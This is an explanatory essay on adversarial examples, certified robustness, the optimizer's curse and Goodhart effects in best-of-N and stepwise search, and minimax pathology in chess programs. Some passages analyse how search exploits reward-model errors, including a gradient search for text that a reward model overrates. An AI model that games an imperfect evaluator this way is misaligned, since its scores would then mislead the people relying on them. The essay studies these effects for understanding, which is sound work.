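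Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared defended networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found average losses of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. (About half the comparisons used a similar design, but all the ImageNet ones used the same design.) We would expect some loss if ordinary networks rely on faint patterns that predict the label but do not survive an attack, since adversarial training discourages their use.

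The same trade-off appears in networks that control simulated robots. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained controllers against an adversary that slightly altered their observations. On four tasks, this cut the reward in undisturbed conditions by 32% to 72%. In the task with a four-legged robot, the ordinary controller scored 5,381 in undisturbed conditions and −3,107 under the worst attack, while the adversarially trained one scored 1,709 and 1,648. They argue that in most such tasks a single controller could in principle be best on both measures. They attribute the trade-off to the strong adversary, which they say creates poor solutions where training gets stuck. Training with an adversary of adjustable strength did better than plain min-max training.

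### Why defences that looked strong fell

Researchers have proposed many other defences, such as cleaning the picture before the network sees it or detecting suspicious inputs. Brau and colleagues say that defences often hold against known attacks and then weaken under stronger or better-tuned ones. The accuracy score doesn't show whether an attack failed because no error exists within the budget or because something in the defence misled the search.

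In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini gives an extreme example from a leading computer-security conference. The defended classifier was 92% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. The attack supplied with it was supposed to lower accuracy, but when Carlini ran it on a sample of pictures, accuracy rose to 100%. He then changed one character of the code to reverse the direction of the search, and accuracy fell to 5%.

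Defences that use randomness are especially easy to overrate. If a network adds fresh noise each time it processes an image, the gradient changes between queries and a standard attack may fail to make steady progress. An attacker who knows about the noise can average the gradient over many queries. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) used features from an image-generating network and reported 56% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 without any adversarial training. Huang and colleagues found that the robust accuracy of this approach dropped substantially when the attack accounted for the randomness. For this reason, RobustBench leaves out defences that depend on randomness at test time. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence, and records the lowest accuracy that any of them achieves.

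### Proofs instead of attacks

Certified robustness avoids the arms race with a proof that no change to the input within the budget alters the network's answer. One approach is to limit how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. A network has Lipschitz constant $K$ if moving the input by a distance $d$ never moves its list of class scores by more than $Kd$.

Suppose the winning class leads the runner-up by a margin $m$. The shortest way to close the gap is to lower the winner's score by $m/2$ and raise the runner-up's by $m/2$, which moves the list of scores by $m/\sqrt{2}$. If distances are ordinary straight-line lengths, the answer therefore cannot change as long as

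$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \frac{m}{K\sqrt{2}}.$$

With $K=1$ and a margin of 0.8, for example, no change to the input shorter than 0.57 can alter the predicted class. The calculation needs only the scores the network has already produced.

A small value for $K$ is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid limit, but for 20 layers with a constant of 2 each the product is over a million, and the guaranteed distance is too small to be useful. Designers therefore build every layer with a constant of 1 and train the network to produce large margins. Exact verification is another method, but it is NP-complete for an ordinary network, so it can become impractical as networks get larger. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability but makes each classification slow.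 Brau and colleagues also warn that a certificate shows only that an answer is stable. If a network is confidently wrong about a picture, a certificate can prove that it gives the same wrong answer for all nearby pictures.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network provably classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, list an earlier CIFAR-10 network with 85.7% clean accuracy and 76.4% certified accuracy. The budget is far smaller than the one for the leaderboard's 75.28%. The certificate covers changes with a total length of 36/255, or 0.14, whereas changing all 3,072 input values by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, about twelve times as much. A fairer comparison is with the best adversarially trained network in Bunzel's survey, which keeps 87.28% accuracy under attack at a length of 0.5. Certified accuracy is still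 well below accuracy under attack, but Hu and colleagues report progress with their own design, which grows to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. At a length of 1, its certified accuracy there is up to 8 percentage points above that of earlier Lipschitz networks.

### What more data and larger networks buy

Adversarial training needs a lot of data. With too little, robustness on new pictures starts to fall during training even while the training loss improves. The most effective remedy so far is to add synthetic pictures from an image generator. Huang and colleagues collect results for CIFAR-10 that show the effect:

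| Synthetic pictures | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The networks and training times differ, so data does not account for all of the gain. Still, clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, which suggests that part of the usual trade-off between them comes from a shortage of data. The returns also diminish quickly. Between the second and third rows, twenty times as many pictures and three times as many training passes added 3.4 percentage points.

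Bartoldson and colleagues measured this more systematically by training networks of eight sizes on synthetic datasets of varying size and quality. For a generator with perfect image quality, one of their formulas for the loss is

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. It corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly a billion times as many as their own best network needed. This is a long extrapolation, and it assumes today's training methods.

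Accuracy may have a limit near 90% because some attacks change what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked pictures, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. By the study's criteria, 727 no longer recognisably showed the original class. Some had become ambiguous, while others looked enough like a different animal or object to fool most of the people too. The benchmark may therefore count a fair description of a picture as an error.

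If people got all the remaining pictures right, they would average about 90% on the full attacked set, close to the limit from the formula. That agreement is suggestive, but the sample was small, with only three raters from the research team. Invalid pictures also explain only part of the gap, since the network scored 79.49% without them and people scored an estimated 96.46%.

Larger models and more training data also help against larger, visible changes to images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models with changes such as coloured patterns, blurring and artistic styles. The attack success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times as much training data, and 13.4 points lower with a model ten times as large. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two effects overlap. Some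 models trained on carefully selected pictures did better than others trained on far more data.

Increasing model size has improved robustness less reliably for language models. Research summarised by Zimmerli and colleagues in 2025 found that larger language models are not consistently more robust, and that for a model of fixed size, extra computing power currently helps attackers more than defenders. Larger models gain more from defensive training, so the balance might eventually shift. Progress is also harder to measure than for images. Carlini says that testing an image defence takes about two days, but doubts that anyone knows how to do the same for a language model. No simple formula defines a harmful answer, and an attack cannot change text in small steps along a gradient as it can change pixels.

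### Are tiny perturbations a realistic test?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that papers on small-perturbation defences mostly study "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Real attackers seldom have to start from a given picture and change it invisibly. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match, for instance, wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers want to see the match and will put up with a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen, so a filter that resists changes of 8/255 may not stop the stream. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who claim a security benefit to describe at least one plausible attacker who would have to follow the rules they study.

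This is a strong argument against treating robust accuracy as a measure of security. But Gilmer and colleagues exempt work with other motives, and they describe adversarial robustness as a case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target for optimisation. That can happen without an attacker. Brau and colleagues likewise keep the word "attack" for convenience but say that their analysis does not depend on intent. Carlini replies that an adversary provides an estimate of the true worst case, because if someone trying to cause a failure can't do it, chance won't either.

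Carlini's argument is convincing for inputs the adversary was allowed to try, but the small budget excludes most of the inputs that might matter. Visible changes also cause failures. In a test by Zimmerli and colleagues, six people averaged over 93% accuracy at every strength of an overlaid pattern, while the accuracy of most of the networks often fell sharply even at the weakest setting. High robust accuracy against strong attacks is reassuring about accidents within the budget, but low robust accuracy does not mean that accidents are common.

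## Why does picking the best score also pick the evaluator's errors?

A search can pick out an evaluator's errors just by choosing the candidate with the highest score, if the scores are imperfect. It doesn't need a game tree, a gradient or a neural network.

As before, write the score of a candidate $z$ as its true value plus an error, $f(z)=q(z)+e(z)$. Suppose that $N$ candidates are all equally good, and that the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. For any one candidate, the evaluator is as likely to go too low as too high. But the candidates differ only in their errors, so the one with the highest score is always the one with the largest error. On average, its score is too high by these amounts:

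| Candidates | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the winner's score | 0.85*s* | 1.5*s* | 2.5*s* | 3.2*s* | 4.9*s* |

For large $N$ the error is somewhat below $s\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which grows without limit, but slowly.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its usual name. It is about analysts who estimate the value of several business projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen project will on average turn out worse than its estimate. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose estimates each have a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. This shortfall drops to 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and to 0.21 when they are 2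 apart, while the chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73% and then 92%. The shortfall is therefore largest when the options are nearly equal, which is also when a wrong choice loses the least value.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, had already described the same effect in programs that learn from rewards. One such method, Q-learning, estimates the future reward of every action. To update an estimate, it takes the immediate reward and adds a slightly reduced copy of the highest estimate among the actions available next. If there are $n$ equally good next actions and the errors are spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, that highest estimate is too high by an average of

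$$\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1},$$

or two-thirds of $\varepsilon$ for five actions. The next update builds on the inflated number, so the errors can accumulate. In a simulated robot task with a maximum final reward of 1, one type of network often learned values that were too high by 10 or more. Thrun and Schwartz expected less inflation in games, because a position often has only a few good moves.

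### An inflated score can still lead to a good choice

Anyone who relies on the winning score as a forecast will be disappointed. Whether the choice itself is bad is a separate matter. Suppose now that the candidates differ in quality, with true values drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and that the errors are as before. A high score then comes partly from quality and partly from luck, in fixed proportions on average:

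$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid f]=\frac{f}{1+s^2}.$$

With $s=1$, a candidate's expected true value is half its score. The winner's expected true value is 1.1 at $N=10$, 1.8 at 100, 2.3 at 1,000 and 3.4 at a million. On average, its score is too high by the same amounts, so a larger search finds a better candidate but overestimates it by more.

The errors need not be independent of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the two be correlated, with variance $a$ for the true values, variance $b$ for the errors and covariance $c$ between them. The real share of a high score is then

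$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}.$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true values vary more than errors do, which guarantees that this share is positive. It can be negative only if scores and true values are negatively correlated overall, which an ordinary test would reveal. They also prove that the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring candidates falls towards zero, even while the average quality of those candidates keeps rising. A weak correlation among them therefore doesn't prove that a search has gone too far.

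Smith and Winkler propose replacing each estimate with the expected true value given that estimate, which here means dividing it by $1+s^2$. When all the errors have the same spread, this correction removes the disappointment without changing the ranking, but it can change the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. For example, a score of 3 with $s=2$ shrinks to 0.6, while a score of 1 with $s=0.5$ shrinks to 0.8. The correction requires knowing how the errors are distributed, which is hard to learn when the errors are rare.

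### One bad score in ten thousand

Suppose the true values are again standard normal, and the evaluator is exact except on one candidate in 10,000, picked at random, which it overrates by 10. By most measures this is an excellent evaluator. Its scores have a correlation of 0.995 with the true values. An evaluator with small normal errors on every candidate ($s=0.1$) has the same correlation, but the two behave very differently in a large search:

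| Candidates | Chance that at least one has a score 10 too high | Winner's expected true value | Same, with small normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 2.5 | 4.8 |

An overrated candidate of average quality scores about 10, while the best of 100,000 ordinary ones scores about 4.4, so a search that finds an overrated candidate will almost certainly choose one. Quality peaks at around 1,000 candidates and then falls, because the growing chance of finding an overrated candidate outweighs the slow improvement in the best ordinary one. About ten of every 100,000 candidates are overrated, and a search of that size returns the best of those ten. Quality rises again in larger searches, but a search through a million does only as well as an error-free search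 through a hundred.

The harm depends on the size of the error. If the evaluator overrated one candidate in 10,000 by 1 instead of 10, those candidates would seldom win, and the few that did would have high true values. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states more generally that maximising a score can go wrong if a bad output scores higher than the truly best one.

The rarity of the error determines how large a search must be before the harm appears. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this in terms of ranks. Let $u$ be the fraction of candidates that score below a given one, and let $Q(u)$ be the expected true value at that rank. The winner of a search through $N$ candidates then has an expected true value of

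$$V_N=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

The weight $Nu^{N-1}$ moves towards the top ranks as $N$ grows. At $N=64$, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. The winner's quality can fall with $N$ only if $Q$ falls somewhere, meaning that candidates with higher scores are worse on average than some with lower ones. In the example above, $Q$ rises until the top ten-thousandth of ranks, where it drops sharply. A test on 1,000 random candidates would miss this fault nine times out of ten. Someone who knew about the fault could easily avoid it by ignoring any score above about 5.9, because such a score is more likely to be an error than a genuine result.

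The decline can also be permanent. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) works through a case with five possible outputs. The best has a true value of 0.9 and a score of 0.8. Two rarer outputs, with probabilities of 3.5% and 0.5%, have true values of 0.4 and 0.1 but scores of 0.92 and 1. The expected true value is 0.31 for a single sample, 0.68 for the best of 8, 0.29 for the best of 100 and 0.10 for the best of 1,000. It doesn't recover with more samples because a large search almost always returns the output that scores 1. When Wahi puts the largest error on the most common output instead, the expected true value falls as soon as the search takes a second sample.

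### Light and heavy tails

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the range in which raising the score strictly lowers the true value. Several theorists argue that whether errors lead to over-optimisation depends mainly on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

An extreme score can arise in two ways: the candidate is very good and the error is large, or the candidate is ordinary and the error is larger still. The second explanation needs more error, and its plausibility depends on how much rarer the bigger error is. Here is how many times rarer an error of size $t+1$ is than one of size $t$, for three kinds of error:

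| Error distribution | $t=5$ | $t=10$ | $t=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 245 | 36,000 | 800 million |
| Laplace, scale 1 (exponential tails) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, density proportional to $t^{-4}$ | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

With normal errors, the extra error becomes so improbable that an extreme score is strong evidence of quality, but with a power law, the extra error barely lowers the probability, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. Gui and colleagues prove that, when true values have an upper limit and errors are independent of them, the winner's true value approaches the best possible as $N$ grows if the errors are normal, and reaches a plateau if they are Laplace. If the errors are heavy-tailed, such as those that follow a power law, it eventually returns to the average of a random pick. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso,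 2024) proves similar results for true values without an upper limit. The expected true value grows without limit as the score rises if the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed. It returns to the average if the errors are heavy-tailed, provided that the true values have a much lighter tail than the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that, for power laws, the score remains an excellent guide if the true values have the heavier tail.

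These theorems describe the limit of an endless search, and a real search may stop long before that. Gui and colleagues simulated searches with up to 512 candidates. When the errors had very heavy tails, quality rose and then fell in every setting they tried. With slightly heavy tails (a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom), quality was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. In the rare-error example, errors never exceed 10, so they are light-tailed and the theory predicts a good outcome in the limit, but a search through 100,000 candidates still does worse than one through 100.

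El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rule of thumb, that selecting a smaller top fraction than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ may be counter-productive, where $\rho$ is the score's correlation with the true value. For a correlation of 0.99, this limit is about 14%. The rule seems too strict in general. It gives 10% for the rare-error evaluator, but stricter selection kept helping until the selected fraction fell to about one in 1,000. No rule based only on the correlation could be right for both evaluators in the example, since they have the same correlation.

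Whether the errors are independent of true value matters as much as the tail of their distribution. Suppose half the candidates are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of −1. The errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for good candidates and 2 for bad ones. Among candidates scoring above 1, the good outnumber the bad by about three to one. Above 3 they are equally common, and above 5 the bad outnumber the good by 43 to one. A large enough search will almost certainly pick a bad candidate, which is worse than a random choice would be on average. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that when errors are normal and their spread depends on quality, a long search ends up at the quality level where the spread is greatest.

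Kwa and colleagues describe a milder case. The evaluator is exact except on middling candidates, with true values between −1 and 1, where it has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling candidates, so the winner's true value can't grow without limit. (They give its limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1, the top of the middling range.)

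An evaluator could score poor candidates less accurately than good ones, for instance if its training data came mainly from competent work. The evidence from real language models is mixed. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) reports that accuracy fell in large searches on standard question sets, whereas Gui and colleagues found few such failures in public data, all of them in code generation.

### Sampling, stepwise search and gradient ascent

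So far, the search has taken $N$ independent samples from a source, such as a language model that writes answers or a program that proposes designs, and kept the one with the best score. This method is called best-of-N. It can return only what the source already produces, and it can't make any output more than $N$ times as likely as it was before. It therefore finds errors that have a probability of at least roughly $1/N$ in the source.

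Wahi uses a standard measure of how far selection moves the outputs away from the source. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's new probability and its old one. For best-of-N it is at most

$$\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is 5.9 for a thousand samples and 12.8 for a million.

Stepwise search can find much larger errors than random sampling with the same number of evaluations. It builds each candidate in stages, scores the partial results, and extends only the best few. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and the search tries 10 options at each step and keeps the best one. All the options are equally good, but the evaluator makes an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$ on each step. After 200 evaluations of single steps, the chosen plan's total score is too high by about $31s$. The best of 200 complete plans picked at random would be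 too high by only about $12s$, and only about one random plan in 340 billion would reach $31s$. Stepwise search can therefore find combinations of errors that are too rare to find by random sampling, as long as each part of the combination scores well when the search evaluates it.

The evaluator's errors also determine which candidates the search considers next. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses a search that extends partial solutions to a problem. If the search keeps only one partial solution at each stage, a single overrated dead end can eliminate every path to the right answer. If it keeps several, this happens only when dead ends outscore the viable paths for all of those places at the same stage. Keeping several helps less when the partial solutions are similar, because the evaluator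 may make the same mistake on all of them.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, estimate how many options a stage can usefully have. In their model, one option is right and has a true lead of $\Delta$ over the $n-1$ wrong ones. The luckiest wrong option gains about $s\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$ from its error, which cancels the lead when

$$n=1+\exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

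A lead of $s$ is enough to search only two options, but $3s$ is enough for about 90, so a modest improvement in the evaluator allows a much wider search. Dalal and colleagues present the formula as a cautious estimate, which assumes that there is only one right option however many the search tries. If right options instead make up a fixed share of the total, a wider search finds more of them, and widening it keeps helping when the errors are normally distributed.

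Gradient ascent changes the input directly, as the attacks on image classifiers do, so the candidates need not come from any natural source. In the linear model used earlier to explain those attacks, aligning all the small changes to a colour image moved the score 388 times as far as a typical random change, while the best of a million random changes would move it only about 4.9 times as far. The aligned change is one of $2^{150{,}528}$ patterns of signs, with one sign for each input value, so no feasible amount of sampling would find it. Gradient ascent can therefore find errors that have practically no chance of appearing in natural data.

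Gradients can also guide a search through text, although words can't change by small amounts. Kwa and colleagues used such a search to find text that a reward model, which evaluates language-model answers, would score highly. The best string had a probability of about $e^{-1340}$ under an ordinary language model. A system that always produced it would have a KL divergence of about 1,340 from that model, compared with at most 12.8 for the best of a million samples. Yet the string scored only 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. Wahi argues that moving further from the source model need not mean more error, because the search may move towards outputs that the evaluator scores correctly.

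## What does alpha-beta search do with evaluation errors?

Alpha-beta search seems risky with an imperfect evaluator, because it takes an exact maximum or minimum at every position in the tree. Silver and colleagues gave this as a reason for AlphaZero to use Monte Carlo tree search instead. They argued that a deep network can capture more about a position than a weighted sum of handwritten features, but may also make spurious errors. Monte Carlo tree search averages over those errors, which then tend to cancel, whereas alpha-beta search carries the largest ones to the root.

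The evidence in 2017 seemed to support the AlphaZero paper's argument. Alpha-beta programs with neural networks had been unable to compete with those that used faster handwritten formulas, and AlphaZero lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish. But the two programs differed in nearly everything, so the match could not show that the search method was the reason for the result. The paper reports no trial of AlphaZero's network inside an alpha-beta search.

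### A single leaf sets the value

A minimax value is always the score of one leaf. In Finin's tree, the leaves are worth 2 and 7 after the left move and 1 and 8 after the right, and the root's value of 2 is the score of the first leaf. If the evaluator gets one leaf wrong by 10 points in a larger tree with a thousand leaves, the average over all the leaves changes by 0.01, but the minimax value can change by as much as 10.

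The effect of an evaluation error depends on which leaf is misjudged. If the evaluator scores the leaf worth 1 as a 5, the right-hand move appears to be worth 5. MAX plays it, and MIN can then hold MAX to 1. But overrating the leaf worth 8 would do no harm, because MIN would still choose the 1. A bad move therefore looks good only if the evaluator overrates every strong reply the opponent has.

Underrating a position does damage more easily than overrating one. A good move looks bad if the evaluator scores any one of the opponent's replies far too low, so in this tree an error on either the 2 or the 7 could make MAX reject the left move. If the opponent had 35 replies and the evaluator badly underrated 1% of positions, independently of one another, it would underrate at least one of the replies about 30% of the time.

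### When deeper search decides worse

Around 1980, Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently found games in which deeper minimax search leads to worse decisions, according to the review in Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*. This effect, called minimax pathology, appears in a simple model where every position is either won or lost for the player to move and offers exactly two moves. The evaluator gives the wrong result for a random fraction $e$ of the leaves.

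A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. If a share $x$ of the leaves are lost, the share one ply higher is $(1-x)^2$. The share stays the same from ply to ply only if

$$x=(1-x)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{3-\sqrt5}{2}\approx 0.382.$$

With any other share, the same player would win from nearly every position near the root of a deep tree, and there would be little to decide. Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, work out how often a one-ply search gets each kind of position wrong:

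| Position, for the player to move | Share of positions | Chance of a misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Both moves lose | 38.2% | $1-(1-e)^2\approx 2e$ |
| Exactly one move wins | 47.2% | $e(1-e)\approx e$ |
| Both moves win | 14.6% | $e^2$ |

Weighting each chance by its share gives

$$0.382\times 2e+0.472\times e\approx 1.24\,e,$$

where the exact factor is $\sqrt5-1$. The same factor applies at every further ply as long as errors are rare. A misreading rate of 1% at the leaves becomes 1.24% one ply up, 1.5% after two plies and about 7.5% after ten. Lost positions cause the growth, because the search recognises one only if it has the right value for both moves.

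Nau (1982) showed in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* that this happens in a real game with a sensible evaluator. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had invented the game to study the efficiency of search. It starts with a board of random ones and zeros. One player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away, the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until a single square remains. If that square is a one, the player who moved last wins. Nau set the share of ones at 38.2% and used the number of ones left on the board as the evaluator.

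Nau then calculated how often a search picks the right move when one of the two moves wins and the other loses, so guessing would be right half the time. With 15 moves left in the game, a one-ply search was right 58.8% of the time, a five-ply search 56.3% and a 13-ply search 50.1%. A 14-ply search was always right, because it got close enough to the end of the game to determine the result. The decline is surprising because deeper searches evaluate positions later in the game, where the evaluator is much more accurate. With three moves left, a one-ply search was right 94.7% of the time.

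Deeper search is more likely to hurt play when players have more options per turn. Nau (1983) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* that, for a certain class of evaluators, this pathology must occur once positions have enough moves. As the search gets deeper, it becomes more likely that all available moves get the highest possible score, so the program has to choose at random. In Pearl's game with six moves left, searching four plies instead of one raised accuracy from 80.9% to 83.3% when players had two options per turn, but lowered it from 63.7% to 57.7% when they had five.

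Wilson, Parker and Nau also propose a remedy. Their program estimates how likely the searched value of each position is to be wrong, compares this with the evaluator's error rate, and keeps either the searched value or the evaluator's direct one, whichever is more reliable. On Pearl's game, with an evaluator that was wrong 10% of the time, ordinary minimax got worse with depth but the new method did not. The method requires the evaluator's error rate to be known, though, and Wilson and colleagues found no equivalent of alpha-beta pruning for it. In a game such as chess, it would therefore have to search much less deeply.

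### Why chess mostly escapes

In practice, chess programs play much better when they search deeper. Kaindl's *Minimaxing* describes a tournament between versions of the program Belle that differed only in search depth. Ratings rose from 1091 Elo at three plies to 2320 at eight, or about 250 points per ply. A 250-point lead means an expected score of about 81%. The eight-ply version beat the seven-ply version by 16½ to 3½.

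The most widely accepted explanation is that neighbouring positions in chess resemble each other. In Pearl's game, the two halves of a board have nothing to do with one another, so a winning position can sit beside a hopeless one. A chess move usually changes one or two squares, and a player who is a queen ahead will still be a queen ahead after most pairs of moves. To test this, Nau kept the rules of Pearl's game but changed how the board was filled. Every branch of the game tree received a value of +1 or −1 at random, and a square became a one if the values on the path leading to it had a positive sum. Neighbouring squares then shared most of their history. With 14 moves left, the share of correct decisions was:

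| Search depth | Pearl's game | Game with similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

Pearl doubted that chess positions are similar enough for this to be the whole explanation, since a stupid move can spoil almost any position. He thought that minimax does amplify errors in chess but that other effects hide the damage. Kaindl replied that a program which examines every legal move spends most of its time on stupid moves, so most of the leaves it reaches are so good for one side that one more mistake would not change the result. Beal used a complete table of results to check the ending of king and pawn against king, and found that wins and losses were clustered strongly enough for deeper search to help.

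Similarity may not be necessary if evaluations are graded. Beal's original model had only wins and losses. Luštrek, in *Pathology in heuristic search*, instead gave positions real-numbered values and added normally distributed noise to represent the evaluator's errors, and the pathology disappeared. One reason is that each move changes the value by a limited amount, so positions far below an evenly balanced root have had time to become clearly won or lost. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of one pawn, the evaluator misjudges which side is ahead 31% of the time when the true lead is half a pawn, but only about once in 740 cases when it is three pawns.

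Taking a maximum or minimum can also reduce noise. Suppose two moves are equally good and the evaluator's independent errors have a standard deviation of $s$. The higher of the two scores is too high by $0.56s$ on average, which is the optimiser's curse again, but its standard deviation is only $0.83s$. If the opponent then chooses the lower of two such values, the standard deviation falls to $0.66s$ and the average error to $0.10s$, because the deflation at the opponent's turn largely offsets the earlier inflation. Luštrek points out that a weaker move often helps, because its score can make up part of the difference when the evaluator underrates the better move.

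This benefit depends on having enough distinct scores. Repeated maximisation and minimisation remove the highest and lowest values, so if the evaluator has only a few possible scores, only two may remain after several plies. The search then matches Beal's model, in which every position is either a win or a loss.

A further explanation is that evaluations become more accurate as the game becomes more decided. Taken literally, this is weak, because accuracy would have to improve very quickly. In the two-move example above, the evaluator's error rate would have to fall by about a fifth per ply to keep the error at the root constant. In Pearl's analysis, which covers a certain class of games and a wide range of evaluators, it would have to fall by more than half. Pearl also showed that pathology disappears if some branches end early, since the program can score a finished game without error.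 But finished games are rare in a chess search, usually less than 0.1% of positions in statistics from the program Merlin. Kaindl thinks that material matters more. Search discovers forced wins and losses of pieces, which a simple evaluator can then score quite reliably.

Errors also do less harm when competing moves share them, because only differences between the errors can change which move is chosen. Zuckerman and his co-authors describe a study of king and rook against king endgames in which deeper search improved the decisions even though it made the values less accurate. The evaluator had a similar bias on all the positions at the edge of the search, so their order stayed roughly right.

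None of these explanations rules out individual positions in which searching deeper makes the program's choice worse. A large study that Zuckerman and colleagues summarise found this pathology in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions from chess endgame tables, although deeper search helped overall. In the African board game Kalah, the pathology occurred throughout the game when players had enough options.

### A small neural network inside alpha-beta

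The 2017 argument received a practical test in August 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a neural network to its alpha-beta search. The network is an NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a type that came from shogi programs. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two matches against the same program with its handwritten evaluation. The network version was 93 Elo stronger over 60,000 fast games, in which it scored 63%, and 89 Elo stronger over 40,000 longer games on more processors. It was stronger even though it examined only half as many positions per second, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*.

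Earlier neural networks had been too slow for alpha-beta search, which needs millions of evaluations a second. NNUE saves most of the work by exploiting the similarity between a position and the one before it. Its inputs record which piece stands on which square relative to a king. Each input that is switched on adds a fixed list of numbers to a running total, which is the network's first layer:

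$$\mathbf{h}=\mathbf{b}+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{active}}\mathbf{w}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the list for input $i$. If a knight moves from f3 to e5, the program does not have to add up the whole board again. It corrects the stored total:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{w}_{\text{knight on f3}}+\mathbf{w}_{\text{knight on e5}}$$

A capture requires one more subtraction. The later layers are small enough to recalculate every time. Näf explains in *NNUE* that the method makes evaluation very fast even without a graphics card.

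Errors in the network do so little damage partly because Stockfish avoids evaluating positions where a static score is least reliable. Suppose a search reaches its depth limit just after a queen has captured a pawn. A count of the pieces shows an extra pawn, but if another pawn can recapture, that side is about to lose its queen. Chess programs handle this with a quiescence search, which continues through captures and other forcing moves until the position is quiet. Silver and colleagues describe this step in the 2016 version of Stockfish, whose programmers considered its raw evaluation accurate only for quiet positions. Quiescence search also limits how much the main search can select for the evaluator's errors, because an overrated position in the middle of an exchange cannot be the leaf that decides the move if the program plays the exchange out first.

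The training data also helps. The first networks learned from the results of searches, so they could anticipate some of what a search would find. Later versions learned from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. The release notes for Stockfish 18 mention over 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela, and those for Stockfish 19 mention hundreds of billions that the developers rescored with a strong Leela network. This gives an alpha-beta program the judgement of a much larger network with much less computation. It could also pass on Leela's mistakes, because learning to match Leela's evaluations more closely does not correct the errors in them.

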